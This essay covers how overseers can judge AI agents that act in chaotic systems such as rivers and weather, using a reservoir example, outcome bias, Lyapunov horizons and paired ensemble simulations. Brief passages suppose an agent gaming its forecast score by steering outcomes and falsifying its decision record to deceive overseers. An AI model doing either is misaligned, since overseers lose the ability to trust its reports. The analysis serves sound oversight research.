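# Overseeing AI agents whose actions play out in chaotic systems

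## Why an outcome in a chaotic system says little about the decision behind it

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, with little human direction at each step. Its overseer is the person, institution or system that judges it and decides whether to trust, correct or retrain it. Overseers usually look first at results, such as whether code runs or a parcel arrives, and count repeated failures against the agent.

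Some agents act on rivers, markets or the weather, which are chaotic systems or behave much like them. Tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the result, so a good decision can lead to a bad result, or the reverse. The overseer also can't compare the result with the counterfactual (what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise), because it never takes place.

### Good decisions and good results

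Managers face a milder form of this difficulty. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) observes that they commonly judge decisions by results, although the results may arrive much later and nobody can see how the rejected alternative would have turned out. Decision analysts therefore judge a decision separately from its result, by how well the choice served the decision maker's goals given what the decision maker could know at the time.

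Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, state that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who regarded every real decision as a bet, so that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome." The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, takes the same view and uses the poker term "resulting" for calling a play bad because it lost the hand. According to the guide, a good decision fits the facts and the organisation's values, is practical, and leaves room to change course when new information comes in. An overseer could check most of that before any result is known.

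### Fixed rules, unknown state

Chaos has a narrower meaning in mathematics than in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) lists four properties of a chaotic system. It is deterministic, so each state has only one possible future. It is nonlinear, which means that effects need not be proportional to their causes. It does not settle into a repeating cycle. It also shows sensitive dependence, which means that two almost identical starting states lead to very different later ones.

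The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across sensitive dependence by accident, as he recounts in a passage quoted in *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013). To re-examine part of a simulated weather record, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the computer. An hour later it had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The computer had stored one value as .506127, according to the American Physical Society, but Lorenz had typed .506, the shorter figure on the printout. The difference grew steadily until it dominated the result. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) then gave the mathematical reason. In bounded systems that never repeat, states that differ imperceptibly can evolve into considerably different ones, so any error in observing the present may rule out an acceptable prediction of the distant future.

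Motter and Campbell explain that two or more things can happen next in a random system, but only one can in a chaotic system. They add that, strictly speaking, only one thing can happen when a die is thrown, too. A chaotic system looks random because observers can't measure its state exactly. Instruments measure the air at scattered points and to a few decimal places, so a great many different atmospheres fit the same readings, and only some of them produce a storm tomorrow. Neither the agent nor the overseer can tell which atmosphere is the real one, so both have to work with odds, just as they would with dice.

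It is hard to establish whether a given market is chaotic in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hourly hog futures prices, where an analyst has a series of numbers but cannot see the mechanism behind them. For an overseer, the label matters less than the unpredictability, but two features of chaos still matter in practice. First, the odds depend on what information an agent has. An agent with better radar may correctly put the chance of a storm at 60% on an evening when a poorly equipped one, also correctly, puts it at 20%. An overseer therefore has to ask what this particular agent could have known. Second, the agent's own action is also a small disturbance. A gambler who switches from red to black can assume that the wheel would have stopped in the same place either way. In a chaotic system, that assumption weakens with time because the action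 itself may eventually alter everything that follows.

### A reservoir before a possible storm

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir above a town, and a storm may arrive overnight. The agent can release water now to make room, or hold it. Releasing loses water worth 10 units. If the storm comes, it does 20 units of damage after a release and 100 without one. The release doesn't affect whether the storm comes, which is a fair assumption over a single night. The best available forecast gives a 20% chance of a storm.

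| | No storm (80%) | Storm (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 14 |
| Hold | 0 | 100 | 20 |

With a 20% chance of a storm, releasing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, and holding has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so releasing is the better decision. But no storm comes on four nights out of five, and on those nights holding loses 10 less than releasing.

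The two choices are equally good when their average costs are equal. If *p* is the probability of a storm, releasing costs 10 + 20*p* on average and holding costs 100*p*. These are equal when 80*p* = 10, so *p* = 12.5%. The agent should release above that probability and hold below it. Meteorologists have used this kind of calculation for decades. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European weather centre ECMWF, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give its simplest version, which is to take precautions when the probability exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. That version would put the threshold at 10/100, or 10%, because it assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Here a storm still causes damage of 20 after a release, so the cost should be divided by the 80 that the release saves.

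The reservoir example also shows why Edwards's version, which considers stakes as well as odds, is safer than the one in the poker analogy. According to the National Academies, successful poker players regard the correct decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. At the reservoir, holding has an 80% probability of "winning" but is still the wrong choice, because the rare loss is so large.

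### Why seeing the other result would not be enough

In statistics, the standard name for the missing counterfactual is Holland's (1986) "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Holland's paper, *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on one case as the difference between the result with the treatment and the result without it. Nobody can observe both results for the same case, but causal knowledge is still possible. One way to get it, which Holland calls the "scientific solution", is to assume that some things stay the same. For example, a person who flicks a light switch feels sure of what would have happened otherwise because the lamp has behaved consistently before. They would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering all evening.

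The reservoir is an unusually easy case because an overseer who sees a storm arrive after a release can look up the cost of holding in the table, provided that the table is right and the storm would have come anyway. But even if both assumptions are true and the overseer knows both costs every morning, those costs don't show whether the decision was good. After a dry night the comparison favours holding, and an overseer who trusts it will correct an agent that was right to release.

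Judging the agent over more nights reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. Suppose the agent faces the same 20% chance of a storm on ten separate nights and releases every time. Releasing costs less in total only if at least two storms arrive, and the probability of fewer than two is about 38%. Over fifty nights, bad luck still makes holding look cheaper about one time in ten. The overseer doesn't know what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and finding out wouldn't remove the luck from the result that did happen.

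Outcomes still have an indirect use, which Baron and Hershey allow: a judge who does not know the decision maker's probabilities can learn something about them from what happened. In the reservoir example, suppose the overseer cannot tell whether the evidence that evening supported a 20% chance of a storm, in which case releasing water was right, or only 5%, in which case it was wasteful, and considers the two equally likely. A dry night lowers the probability of the first case from 50% to about 46%, while a storm raises it to 80%. The common outcome therefore provides very little information and the rare one much more. In both cases the information is only about what the odds were, so an overseer who already knows the odds learns nothing more about that night's decision from the outcome.

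### What weather forecasting offers

A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of a storm tonight is in much the same position as the agent. Tonight happens only once, and neither a storm nor a dry sky would prove the forecast wrong. Meteorologists nevertheless have a long practice of judging such forecasts, which they call verification. By Murphy's account, it attracted relatively little attention before 1880. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, later proposed a way to score probability forecasts over a series of occasions. Brier worried that a badly designed score would lead forecasters to announce something other than what they expect in order to improve their scores. The same worry applies to an agent that is rewarded in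 training for its score.

The main method is to judge forecasts in groups. A guide from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify, and recommends checking a set of them against what happened. For example, if a forecaster gave a 20% chance of a storm on each of many nights, storms should have come on roughly one in five of them, even if the nights differed in every detail.

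The guide also describes three ways a forecast can be good, all of which apply to agents. A forecast has *consistency* if it matches the forecaster's real judgement, *quality* if it matches what happened, and *value* if it helps someone decide. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. An agent could forecast storms very well and still open the gates at the wrong threshold, so good forecasts alone do not show that its decisions are good.

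### The forecaster watches, the agent acts

One large difference between the two cases is that an agent, unlike a weather forecaster, changes the outcome on which the overseer judges it. Methods that assume the agent doesn't affect what is being measured can therefore mislead.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces a related problem in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast influences the economy and so undermines itself. Traffic predictions can do the same, since drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it. Machine learning researchers call such predictions performative, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that they offer two routes to a small error. A model can learn, which means predicting better under present conditions, or steer, which means shifting conditions toward something easier to predict. If an overseer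 scores the reservoir agent on its forecasts of the river level below the dam, the agent can steer by forecasting a high river and opening the gates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) warns more generally that although forecasters can always find predictions that affect events and still agree with observed frequencies, such predictions are not always desirable.

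A partial remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic, in which cases always stay low with distancing and always rise without it. If policy makers respond to a single forecast, it will be wrong, because a forecast of many cases leads to distancing and a forecast of few does not. A pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the policy makers do.

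This suggests that the reservoir agent should make three forecasts before it acts: the chance of a storm, the damage if it releases water, and the damage if it holds the water back. The overseer can check the first with the usual methods for checking weather forecasts, since the gates do not affect the storm. The other two are harder to check because each night tests only the forecast for the action the agent took. If the agent always releases water, its forecasts for holding back could be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing.

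### The evidence an overseer can collect

Simulation is the most direct way to estimate what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The overseer runs a model of the weather and the river with the gates open and again with them closed, from many slightly different starting states that all fit the evening's measurements. The comparison is only as good as the model's representation of the real river. Forecasts that the agent states before acting are easier to collect, and the overseer can check the agent's stated probabilities against the results of many nights, even when each result is mostly luck.

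The overseer can also compare the agent's costs with those of a reference policy, a fixed way of acting such as never releasing, or releasing whenever the official forecast exceeds 12.5%. This guards against crediting the agent for an easy season. A field trial randomly assigns control each night to either the agent or the usual operator. This is Holland's second way around the missing counterfactual, the "statistical solution", which estimates the average effect over many nights but not the effect on any single night.

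The last kind of evidence is the agent's record of the decision, which contains the measurements it had, the odds it put on a storm, the options it considered and the time it chose. This is the only evidence here that bears directly on one night's decision, and it lets the overseer judge that decision without waiting to see what the weather does. It is also the easiest to falsify. Baron and Hershey note that judging by outcomes is fallible but becomes most useful when decision makers know far more than their judges and have a motive to deceive them about what they know. An overseer who cannot trust the agent's record has to give more weight to results again, even though luck affects them.

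## How long the effect of an action can be traced

An overseer who resorts to judging an agent by its results has to decide which results to count. If the reservoir agent releases water on Monday night, the river level on Tuesday morning clearly depends on that choice. Whether a storm three weeks later also depends on it is much harder to say. Chaos theory gives an estimate of how long the connection lasts. Meteorologists developed that estimate for forecast errors, so applying it to an agent's actions is an inference, not an established finding.

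### How a small difference grows

If two copies of a chaotic system differ by a very small amount *d*, the gap between them grows on average by the same percentage in each unit of time, so after a time *t* it is *d* × e^(*Lt*). The average growth rate *L* is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

The gap can't grow forever, because temperatures and river levels stay within a certain range. It levels off at some size *D*, when the two copies differ as much as two states picked at random. Setting *d* × e^(*LT*) equal to *D* and solving for *T* gives the time this takes:

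*T* = (1/*L*) ln(*D*/*d*)

The predictability horizon *T* is the time after which a forecast from the present state, measured with error *d*, is no better than the long-run average.

Lorenz's 1963 paper contains a system small enough to try this on. It describes a fluid heated from below with three equations:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)
d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*
d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Here *x* measures how fast the fluid turns over, while *y* and *z* describe how its temperature varies from side to side and from bottom to top. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so a small gap doubles roughly every 0.77 time units. Since *x* ranges from about −20 to 20, two unrelated values typically differ by about 10. A nudge of 0.05 grows into a gap of that size after ln(200)/0.906, or about 5.8 time units.

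| Initial difference | Time until it reaches 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 5.8 |
| 0.005 | 8.4 |
| 0.0005 | 10.9 |

Making the nudge ten times smaller each time adds only about 2.5 units to the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 5.8 units would require a nudge 200 times smaller.

These figures are averages. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) notes that Lyapunov exponents strictly apply only to infinitely small errors over infinitely long times, whereas real errors have a finite size and grow over a finite time. Growth also depends on where the system starts. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows this with a small ring of starting points in the same three-variable system. From one place, the ring travels without growing. From a slightly lower one, it stretches into a banana shape. From a point midway between the two halves of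 the system's path, it spreads so widely that no prediction is possible. An overseer should therefore expect the horizon to be much longer on some nights than on others.

### Why better measurements stop helping

By the formula, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like if they make *d* small enough. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that this is probably not true of the atmosphere. Unlike the three-variable system, the atmosphere has small parts inside larger ones. A low-pressure system contains clouds, and each cloud contains turbulent eddies.

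*Predictability* (Lorenz, 1972), the talk that made the butterfly famous, says that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in roughly three days, while errors in finer structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. The fine errors then cause errors in the broad pattern. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz estimated that after a day or so these resulting errors would reach about one degree of temperature and one metre per second of wind, and would keep doubling every three days. Halving the errors in the broad pattern would by itself extend the forecast by three days, while halving the errors in the fine structure would be far harder and add only hours.

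Palmer expresses this as a sum. Suppose a weather model gives good forecasts for seven days, and a new computer lets it represent features half the size. If errors in those smaller features grow twice as fast, the improvement adds three and a half days instead of seven. The next halving adds one and three-quarters. Even after infinitely many halvings, forecasts would be good for only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. In the three-variable system, each improvement adds the same amount, so the total can grow without limit.

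*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) expresses the idea with a growth rate that rises as the error shrinks. If a difference of size *s* grows at the rate *a*/*s*^*b*, with *a* and *b* both positive, adding up the time it spends at each size gives

*T* = (*D*^*b* − *d*^*b*)/(*ab*)

With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *D* = 14, the horizon is 14 − *d* days. Reducing the initial error *d* from 1 to 0.1 lengthens the horizon from 13 days to 13.9, and removing almost all the rest adds only another tenth of a day. Palmer quotes Lorenz as saying that the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error."

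Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether this limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion. If the limit holds, more instruments around the reservoir would help the overseer only up to a point.

### Two weeks or a month?

Estimates of the limit for weather have varied from the start. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* lists figures of 7 days from Thompson in 1957, 10 from Robinson in 1967 and about 14 from Lorenz in 1969. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) trace the familiar two-week figure instead to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. With Lorenz's doubling time of three days, the same growth would take eight and a half days, so the figure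 depends heavily on the model behind it. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* re-examines this early work and suggests that prediction beyond two weeks is not impossible. Vonich and Hakim also cite more detailed simulations that put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim worked backwards from weather that had already happened, using GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They then made those changes and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times and gradually lengthening the period that the forecast had to match. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the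 state of the atmosphere, yet they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average.

For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and matched the forecast to 32 days of weather. These hindcasts (forecasts made afterwards for past dates) still had statistically significant skill at 33 days, and they met the usual standard for practical usefulness until day 27.5.

The same starting states helped a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Part of the gap may exist because Pangu-Weather starts from one moment and GraphCast from two. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that their changes to the starting states corrected for GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the states themselves.

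Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the 33-day figure look less secure. They left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. Over 36 starting dates, this reduced the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting states, so a good fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They are now unsure whether the earlier result shows a longer natural limit, and ask at what point it becomes overfitting, which means matching one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything more general. The earlier experiments give some evidence against pure overfitting, because forecasts from starting states adjusted to match only 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30.

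Even if a month is the true limit, forecasters can't yet forecast that far ahead. Vonich and Hakim's method finds a state of the atmosphere that fits today's measurements and leads, in the model, to next month's weather. The method needs next month's weather to find that state, and they have no way to find it in real time.

An overseer judging a past action can use records of the later weather to correct only the simulation that includes the action. No record exists of the weather that would have followed without the action, and adjustments that hide a model's faults in the first simulation may not hide them in the second.

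### From forecast errors to actions

The same reasoning applies to an agent's action, which is also a small disturbance. Suppose the overseer could run the world twice, once with Monday's release and once without. At first the two runs would differ only around the dam and the river. The difference would then spread and grow until the runs were as different as two states picked at random.

After that point, the release greatly changes what happens, but in ways no one can predict. Suppose storms come on 20% of nights on average and the two runs have become unrelated. On 16% of nights a storm comes only in the run with the release, and on another 16% only in the run without it. The release therefore determines whether there is a storm on nearly a third of nights, but it doesn't change how often storms come.

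If a storm hits the town on one of those nights, there is an 80% chance that it would not have come without the release. This is a weak reason for an overseer to blame the agent, because the same is true of every lorry that drove through the valley on Monday evening, if its disturbance also had time to grow. Lorenz's talk opens by observing that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, so can all the others, and that a flap can just as well prevent one.

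The "attribution horizon" (there is no standard term) is the time after which the effect of one action can no longer be told from chance. It depends on how precisely the overseer knows the starting state. In the three-variable system, a nudge of 0.05 takes 5.8 time units to separate the two runs completely. An overseer who knew the starting state to within 0.005 could calculate roughly where each run was until about 8.4 units, but one who knew it only to within 0.05 would lose track of both at 5.8. Once the measurement error has grown to full size, nobody can work out which way the nudge pushed the system, even if the nudge was large. For a single push, the attribution horizon is therefore roughly the same as the predictability horizon.

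An overseer who uses a learned simulator to estimate how long an action's effect can be traced may get a figure that is much too long. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving small, fast motions out of the training data made errors in a test system grow about eight times too slowly.

Some effects can also be traced beyond the horizon for the weather. The water released on Monday may still be missing from the reservoir a month later, and the overseer can measure how much. Lorenz noted in 1972 that weekly rainfall totals may be predictable further ahead than the full weather pattern, and in 1975 that sea temperatures change more slowly than conditions in the air above. The overseer should therefore set a separate horizon for each result, with a long one for stored water and a short one for storms.

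### Sustained policies

A policy that stays in force keeps pushing outcomes in the same direction, which makes its effects easier to find. Loading a die, for example, changes how often a six comes up, and anyone who throws the die enough times can measure the change, even though they still can't reliably predict the next throw.

Lorenz drew a similar distinction for climate in 1975. Predictability of the first kind concerns what will happen when, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. Predictability of the second kind concerns how the statistics would respond to a changed condition, such as Lorenz's example of a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Climate projections are still of the second kind. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that these projections estimate how statistics change under new conditions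 and do not try to predict the weather on a specific day decades ahead.

The same reasoning suggests that an overseer can judge an agent's policy long after the effects of its individual actions have become untraceable. It does take a lot of data. Suppose the river passes a warning mark on 20% of nights under the old rule for the gates and on 15% under the agent's. If *p* and *q* are the two frequencies and the nights are independent, the expected difference is twice its standard error after about

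4[*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)²

nights under each rule, which comes to 460. Even then, the overseer would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. If the agent's rule lowered the frequency by only 2.5 percentage points, the number would rise to about 1,950. Lorenz gave the same warning about climate: when samples are small, the difference between them may bear little resemblance to the true difference.

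The problem is worse because nights are not independent. A wet season can last for months, so 460 consecutive nights contain much less information than 460 nights scattered over many years. Lorenz concluded from this that the easier it is to predict the coming months, the harder it is to measure the effect of a changed condition, because those months are not typical of the long run. He recommended running simulations that measure such effects for longer than the climate can be predicted. A comparison of two policies should also run that long.

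A single action can change long-run frequencies in one case, when a system has two or more possible climates and stays forever in whichever one it reaches. Lorenz called such systems intransitive, and he did not know whether the Earth is one of them. In an intransitive system, one push at the wrong moment could have permanent effects. Similarly, if the agent lets the dam burst, the river will behave differently for years. When an action could tip a system in this way, the attribution horizon does not justify ignoring later results.

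### Which question suits which time span

| Time span | What results can help to answer | Reservoir example |
|---|---|---|
| Within the attribution horizon | Did this action help or do harm? | Was the river lower on Tuesday because of Monday's release? |
| Beyond it, after a single action | What lasting change did the action make? | How much of the missing water has the rain replaced? |
| Many times longer, under one policy | Does this way of acting make bad results rarer? | Does the river pass the warning mark less often? |

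For weather, the attribution horizon is probably between a few days and a few weeks, depending on the night and on what the overseer wants to measure. For a market, the overseer may have no reliable growth rate to put into the formula.

Comparing long-run frequencies also requires the agent to keep the same policy throughout. A developer who retrains the reservoir agent every month will never collect 460 nights under one version. The overseer could pool results from several versions, but this would measure their average performance and could miss a recent decline. A simulator can supply many more nights for each version.

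## Simulating what would have happened without the action

A simulator also lets an overseer run the same week twice, which is impossible in the real world. The simplest method is a single replay. The overseer reconstructs Monday evening's conditions as well as possible, removes the agent's release of water, runs the model forward, and compares the simulated week with the real one. In a chaotic system, the replay soon diverges from what would have happened without the release, even if the model is nearly perfect.

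### Why a single replay fails

The formal version of a replay uses a structural causal model, a set of equations relating each quantity to its causes, with "noise" terms for everything the equations leave out. The calculation has three steps. *Abduction* works out the noise from the observations. *Action* changes the equations to include the alternative choice. *Prediction* solves the changed equations with the same noise.

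The method works over a single night when the effects on the river simply add up. Suppose the river in the town rose from 2.0 metres on Monday to 3.1 on Tuesday, and the overseer knows that the release added 0.3. In the abduction step, the overseer attributes the other 0.8 metres of the rise to the rain and everything else. In the action step, the overseer sets the release to zero, and in the prediction step calculates a level of 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 metres for Tuesday.

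Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tried the same three steps on chaotic systems in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*. They simulated Lorenz's three-variable system and the similar Rössler system, with random disturbances in the motion and random errors in the measurements. Using only the measurements, they estimated the true path, the disturbances and the parameters (the fixed numbers in the equations, such as the 28 in Lorenz's). They then asked how the path would have run if *x* had started 0.0001 higher.

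The reconstructed factual path, the one that actually happened, was quite accurate, but the counterfactual paths diverged widely from the correct ones. In the Lorenz system, this began at around step 500 with the true parameters, around step 300 with the best estimates, and around step 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range that fitted the measurements. By comparison, in logistic growth, a non-chaotic system in which a population rises towards a ceiling, the counterfactual path stayed close to the correct one even when the starting value was doubled from 10 to 20, as long as the parameters were right or nearly right.

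In the chaotic systems, measurements kept correcting the factual path, but there were none to correct the counterfactual path. Aalaila and colleagues conclude that a causal model may be adequate for prediction but unreliable for counterfactuals.

Their test was easy in some respects, since they knew the form of the equations and had the complete series of measurements. But it was also hard, because they compared each counterfactual path with one calculated without random disturbances, although the factual path had them. Even with perfect abduction, a replay would have drifted away from the disturbance-free path, so the step numbers are a poor guide to how soon a replay would fail elsewhere.

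Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues found in *Seeding Chaos* (2018) that any difference between two runs of a weather model quickly spreads tiny changes through all the model's variables, many times faster than sound. No real effect of a release could travel that fast. Ancell (2017), in *The Effects of the Amplification of Numerical Noise through Chaos*, traces such changes to numerical noise, which chaos can then amplify. A replay without the release might therefore lack a storm a thousand miles away solely because of the computer's arithmetic. *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (2018), by the same group, raises this problem for research on accidental weather modification. Such research can be used to work out how irrigation affects the weather days later and thousands of miles away, which is much like tracing the effect of an agent's action.

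Researchers who study deliberate weather modification have also often relied on single replays. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for treating one simulation without an intervention as the truth and comparing it with one simulation with the intervention, over a period too long for the weather to be predictable. They say this amounts to assuming that predictability has no limit.

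### Comparing two sets of simulations

The way around this is to compare odds instead of paths. Weather centres already run ensembles, which are many simulations (members) started from slightly different but equally plausible states. An overseer could run one ensemble with the agent's action and another without it, and count how often a particular result occurs in each. Applying this to an agent's decisions is an extension of the practice, but the steps are straightforward:

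1. When the agent acts, store its record of the decision, including the measurements it had, and the version of the weather model in use.
2. Define the result of interest in advance, for example "the river passes 4 metres in the town before midnight on Wednesday". Otherwise the overseer may pick whichever result happens to look bad.
3. Generate many starting states that fit the stored measurements. Leave out anything measured later, because the agent could not have known it.
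4. Run each starting state twice, once with the action and once with the alternative.
5. Count the members in which the result occurs, and compare the two totals.

The overseer has to decide what the agent does in the simulations without the action. If the agent hadn't released water on Monday, it might have done so on Tuesday. The overseer can let a copy of the agent keep making decisions in both sets of simulations, which measures the effect of releasing water on Monday in particular. Or the overseer can keep the gates shut throughout the set without Monday's release, which measures the effect of releasing water at all.

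Suppose the agent released water into a river that was already high, and the town flooded on Wednesday. In the simulations, the risk of a flood is *p*₁ = 3% with the release and *p*₀ = 2% without it. Two standard measures express the difference:

risk ratio = *p*₁/*p*₀ = 3/2 = 1.5

attributable fraction = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = 1/3

The release made a flood one and a half times as likely. Over many similar releases, a third of the floods that followed would be extra ones. This doesn't mean the release supplied a third of the water.

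Neither measure shows whether the decision was good. Adding one percentage point to the risk of a flood on Wednesday might be sensible if it avoided a greater risk of the dam failing on Thursday. The overseer should also record both probabilities, not just the ratio, because the ratio would still be 1.5 if the risk had risen from 0.002% to 0.003%, an increase that hardly matters.

### How many members are enough?

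An estimated probability depends partly on which starting states happened to be in the ensemble. If the true probability is *p* and there are *n* independent members, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a probability of 20%, that is 5.7 percentage points with 50 members and 1.3 with 1,000.

Comparing the risks of rare outcomes takes far more members. If the flood risk is 2% without the release and 3% with it, the chance that none of 50 members floods is 36% without the release and 22% with it, so 50 members in each set can't show whether the release made any difference. Even 1,000 in each set may not be enough. The overseer would expect about 20 floods without the release and 30 with it, but if the two sets were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.86 to 2.6, which includes the possibility that the release made floods slightly less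 likely.

This is why step 4 uses each starting state twice. The technique is called common random numbers: both alternatives get the same chance events, so their difference is less noisy. If the simulator draws random numbers as it runs, both members of a pair should get the same ones. Only the pairs that disagree then affect the comparison. If a share *b* of the pairs flood only with the release and a share *c* only without it, the standard error of the difference in risk is

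√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

The table gives two extreme cases for 1,000 pairs. The risks are 3% and 2% in both.

| | Flood only with the release | Flood only without it | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs still closely matched | 10 | 0 | 0.3 points |
| Pairs completely unrelated | 29 | 19 | 0.7 points |

The overseer would need about 400 pairs in the first case and 1,950 in the second for the one-point difference to be twice its standard error. Pairing therefore saves a lot of computing soon after the action, but the saving shrinks as the members of each pair diverge and is gone once they are unrelated.

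The table also shows why the overseer should use the attributable fraction to assign blame. In the second case, 29 of the 30 floods that followed a release did not happen in the matching run without one, but most of these differences are due to chance, because the two runs have become unrelated. The attributable fraction subtracts the 19 floods that the release prevented and counts only the net increase of ten, so it is one third in both cases. Numerical noise should also do little harm here, because it moves floods from one member to another without systematically adding any.

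### How climate scientists use AI weather models

Climate scientists make a similar comparison when they ask how much human-made climate change contributed to a heatwave or storm. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (Loer, Schillinger and Sippel, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The risk-based approach estimates how much more likely a whole class of events has become. The storyline approach takes the winds and pressure patterns of one real event as given and estimates how that event would have turned out in a cooler or warmer climate.

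Both approaches could help an overseer, but for different purposes. The ensemble method described above is risk-based and uses only what the agent could have known, so it is better suited to judging the agent's decision. In a storyline version, the overseer would take the storm that actually came and calculate how much higher the river stood because of the release. That gives a more precise answer about the damage, but it relies on hindsight and assumes that the release didn't alter the storm.

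AI weather models greatly reduce the computing needed for such comparisons, because they produce a global forecast in minutes on an ordinary computer. In *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events*, Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues (2024) applied one model, FourCastNet-v2, to three past events. They used ten climate simulations to estimate how conditions in 1980–2014 differed from those in 1850–1900. They then subtracted that difference from the real state of the atmosphere a few days before each event, and ran the model from both the real and altered states. Their ensembles consisted of forecasts started on different days.

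According to these forecasts, climate change made the Iberian heatwave of August 2018 about 1.5 °C hotter, which agrees well with studies made after the event. It lowered the central pressure of Hurricane Florence by 2 to 3 hectopascals (hPa) and strengthened the winds near its eye by 2 to 4 metres per second, but hardly changed its path. The effect on Storm Ciarán in 2023 was smaller, at about 1 hPa and 1 metre per second, and the change in pressure was not statistically significant. Both effects disappeared in forecasts started more than about four days ahead, probably because the model could not predict that the storm would form.

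Loer and colleagues trained a neural network on 90 climate simulations. Given a weather pattern and a level of global warming, the network generates many possible temperature maps, so it yields probabilities as well as a single best estimate. They applied it to the weather pattern behind the European heatwave of 2003. The estimated temperature rose from 29.3 °C in 2003 to 30.3 °C in the climate expected for 2028 and 32.1 °C in that expected for 2053. Heat like that of 2003 became 2.1 times as likely in the 2028 climate and 3.2 times as likely in the 2053 climate. To check some of their counterfactuals, they used other researchers' simulations, which they had kept out of the training data. Those researchers had run a climate model twice with almost the same winds, once with modern and once with pre-industrial conditions.

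These results show that learned models can compare two worlds. But climate change warms the whole atmosphere, while opening a gate disturbs a few square kilometres of it, so a model that is reliable for climate change may not be reliable for the gate.

### When the simulator is wrong

Adding more runs reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated river floods too easily, even a million runs will give a very precise but wrong probability of flooding. Comparing the simulator's probabilities with real floods tests it only for actions the agent has taken, and the same limit applies to checking the agent's own forecasts.

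Some errors partly cancel because they affect both sets of simulations. The forecasts of Hurricane Florence put its central pressure 10 to 20 hPa too high, an error several times the 2 to 3 hPa that Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues attribute to climate change. Their estimate can still be right if the error is nearly the same in both climates, though they say more research is needed on how such errors affect the result. An error in how fast small differences grow is worse because it can't cancel. It changes the difference between the two sets, which is what the overseer wants to measure.

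Learned weather models have this fault. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran six of them from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They did the same with ICON, a conventional physics-based model, at a resolution fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly. In ICON, the differences grew fastest where it was raining, and their energy increased about 100,000-fold in twelve hours.

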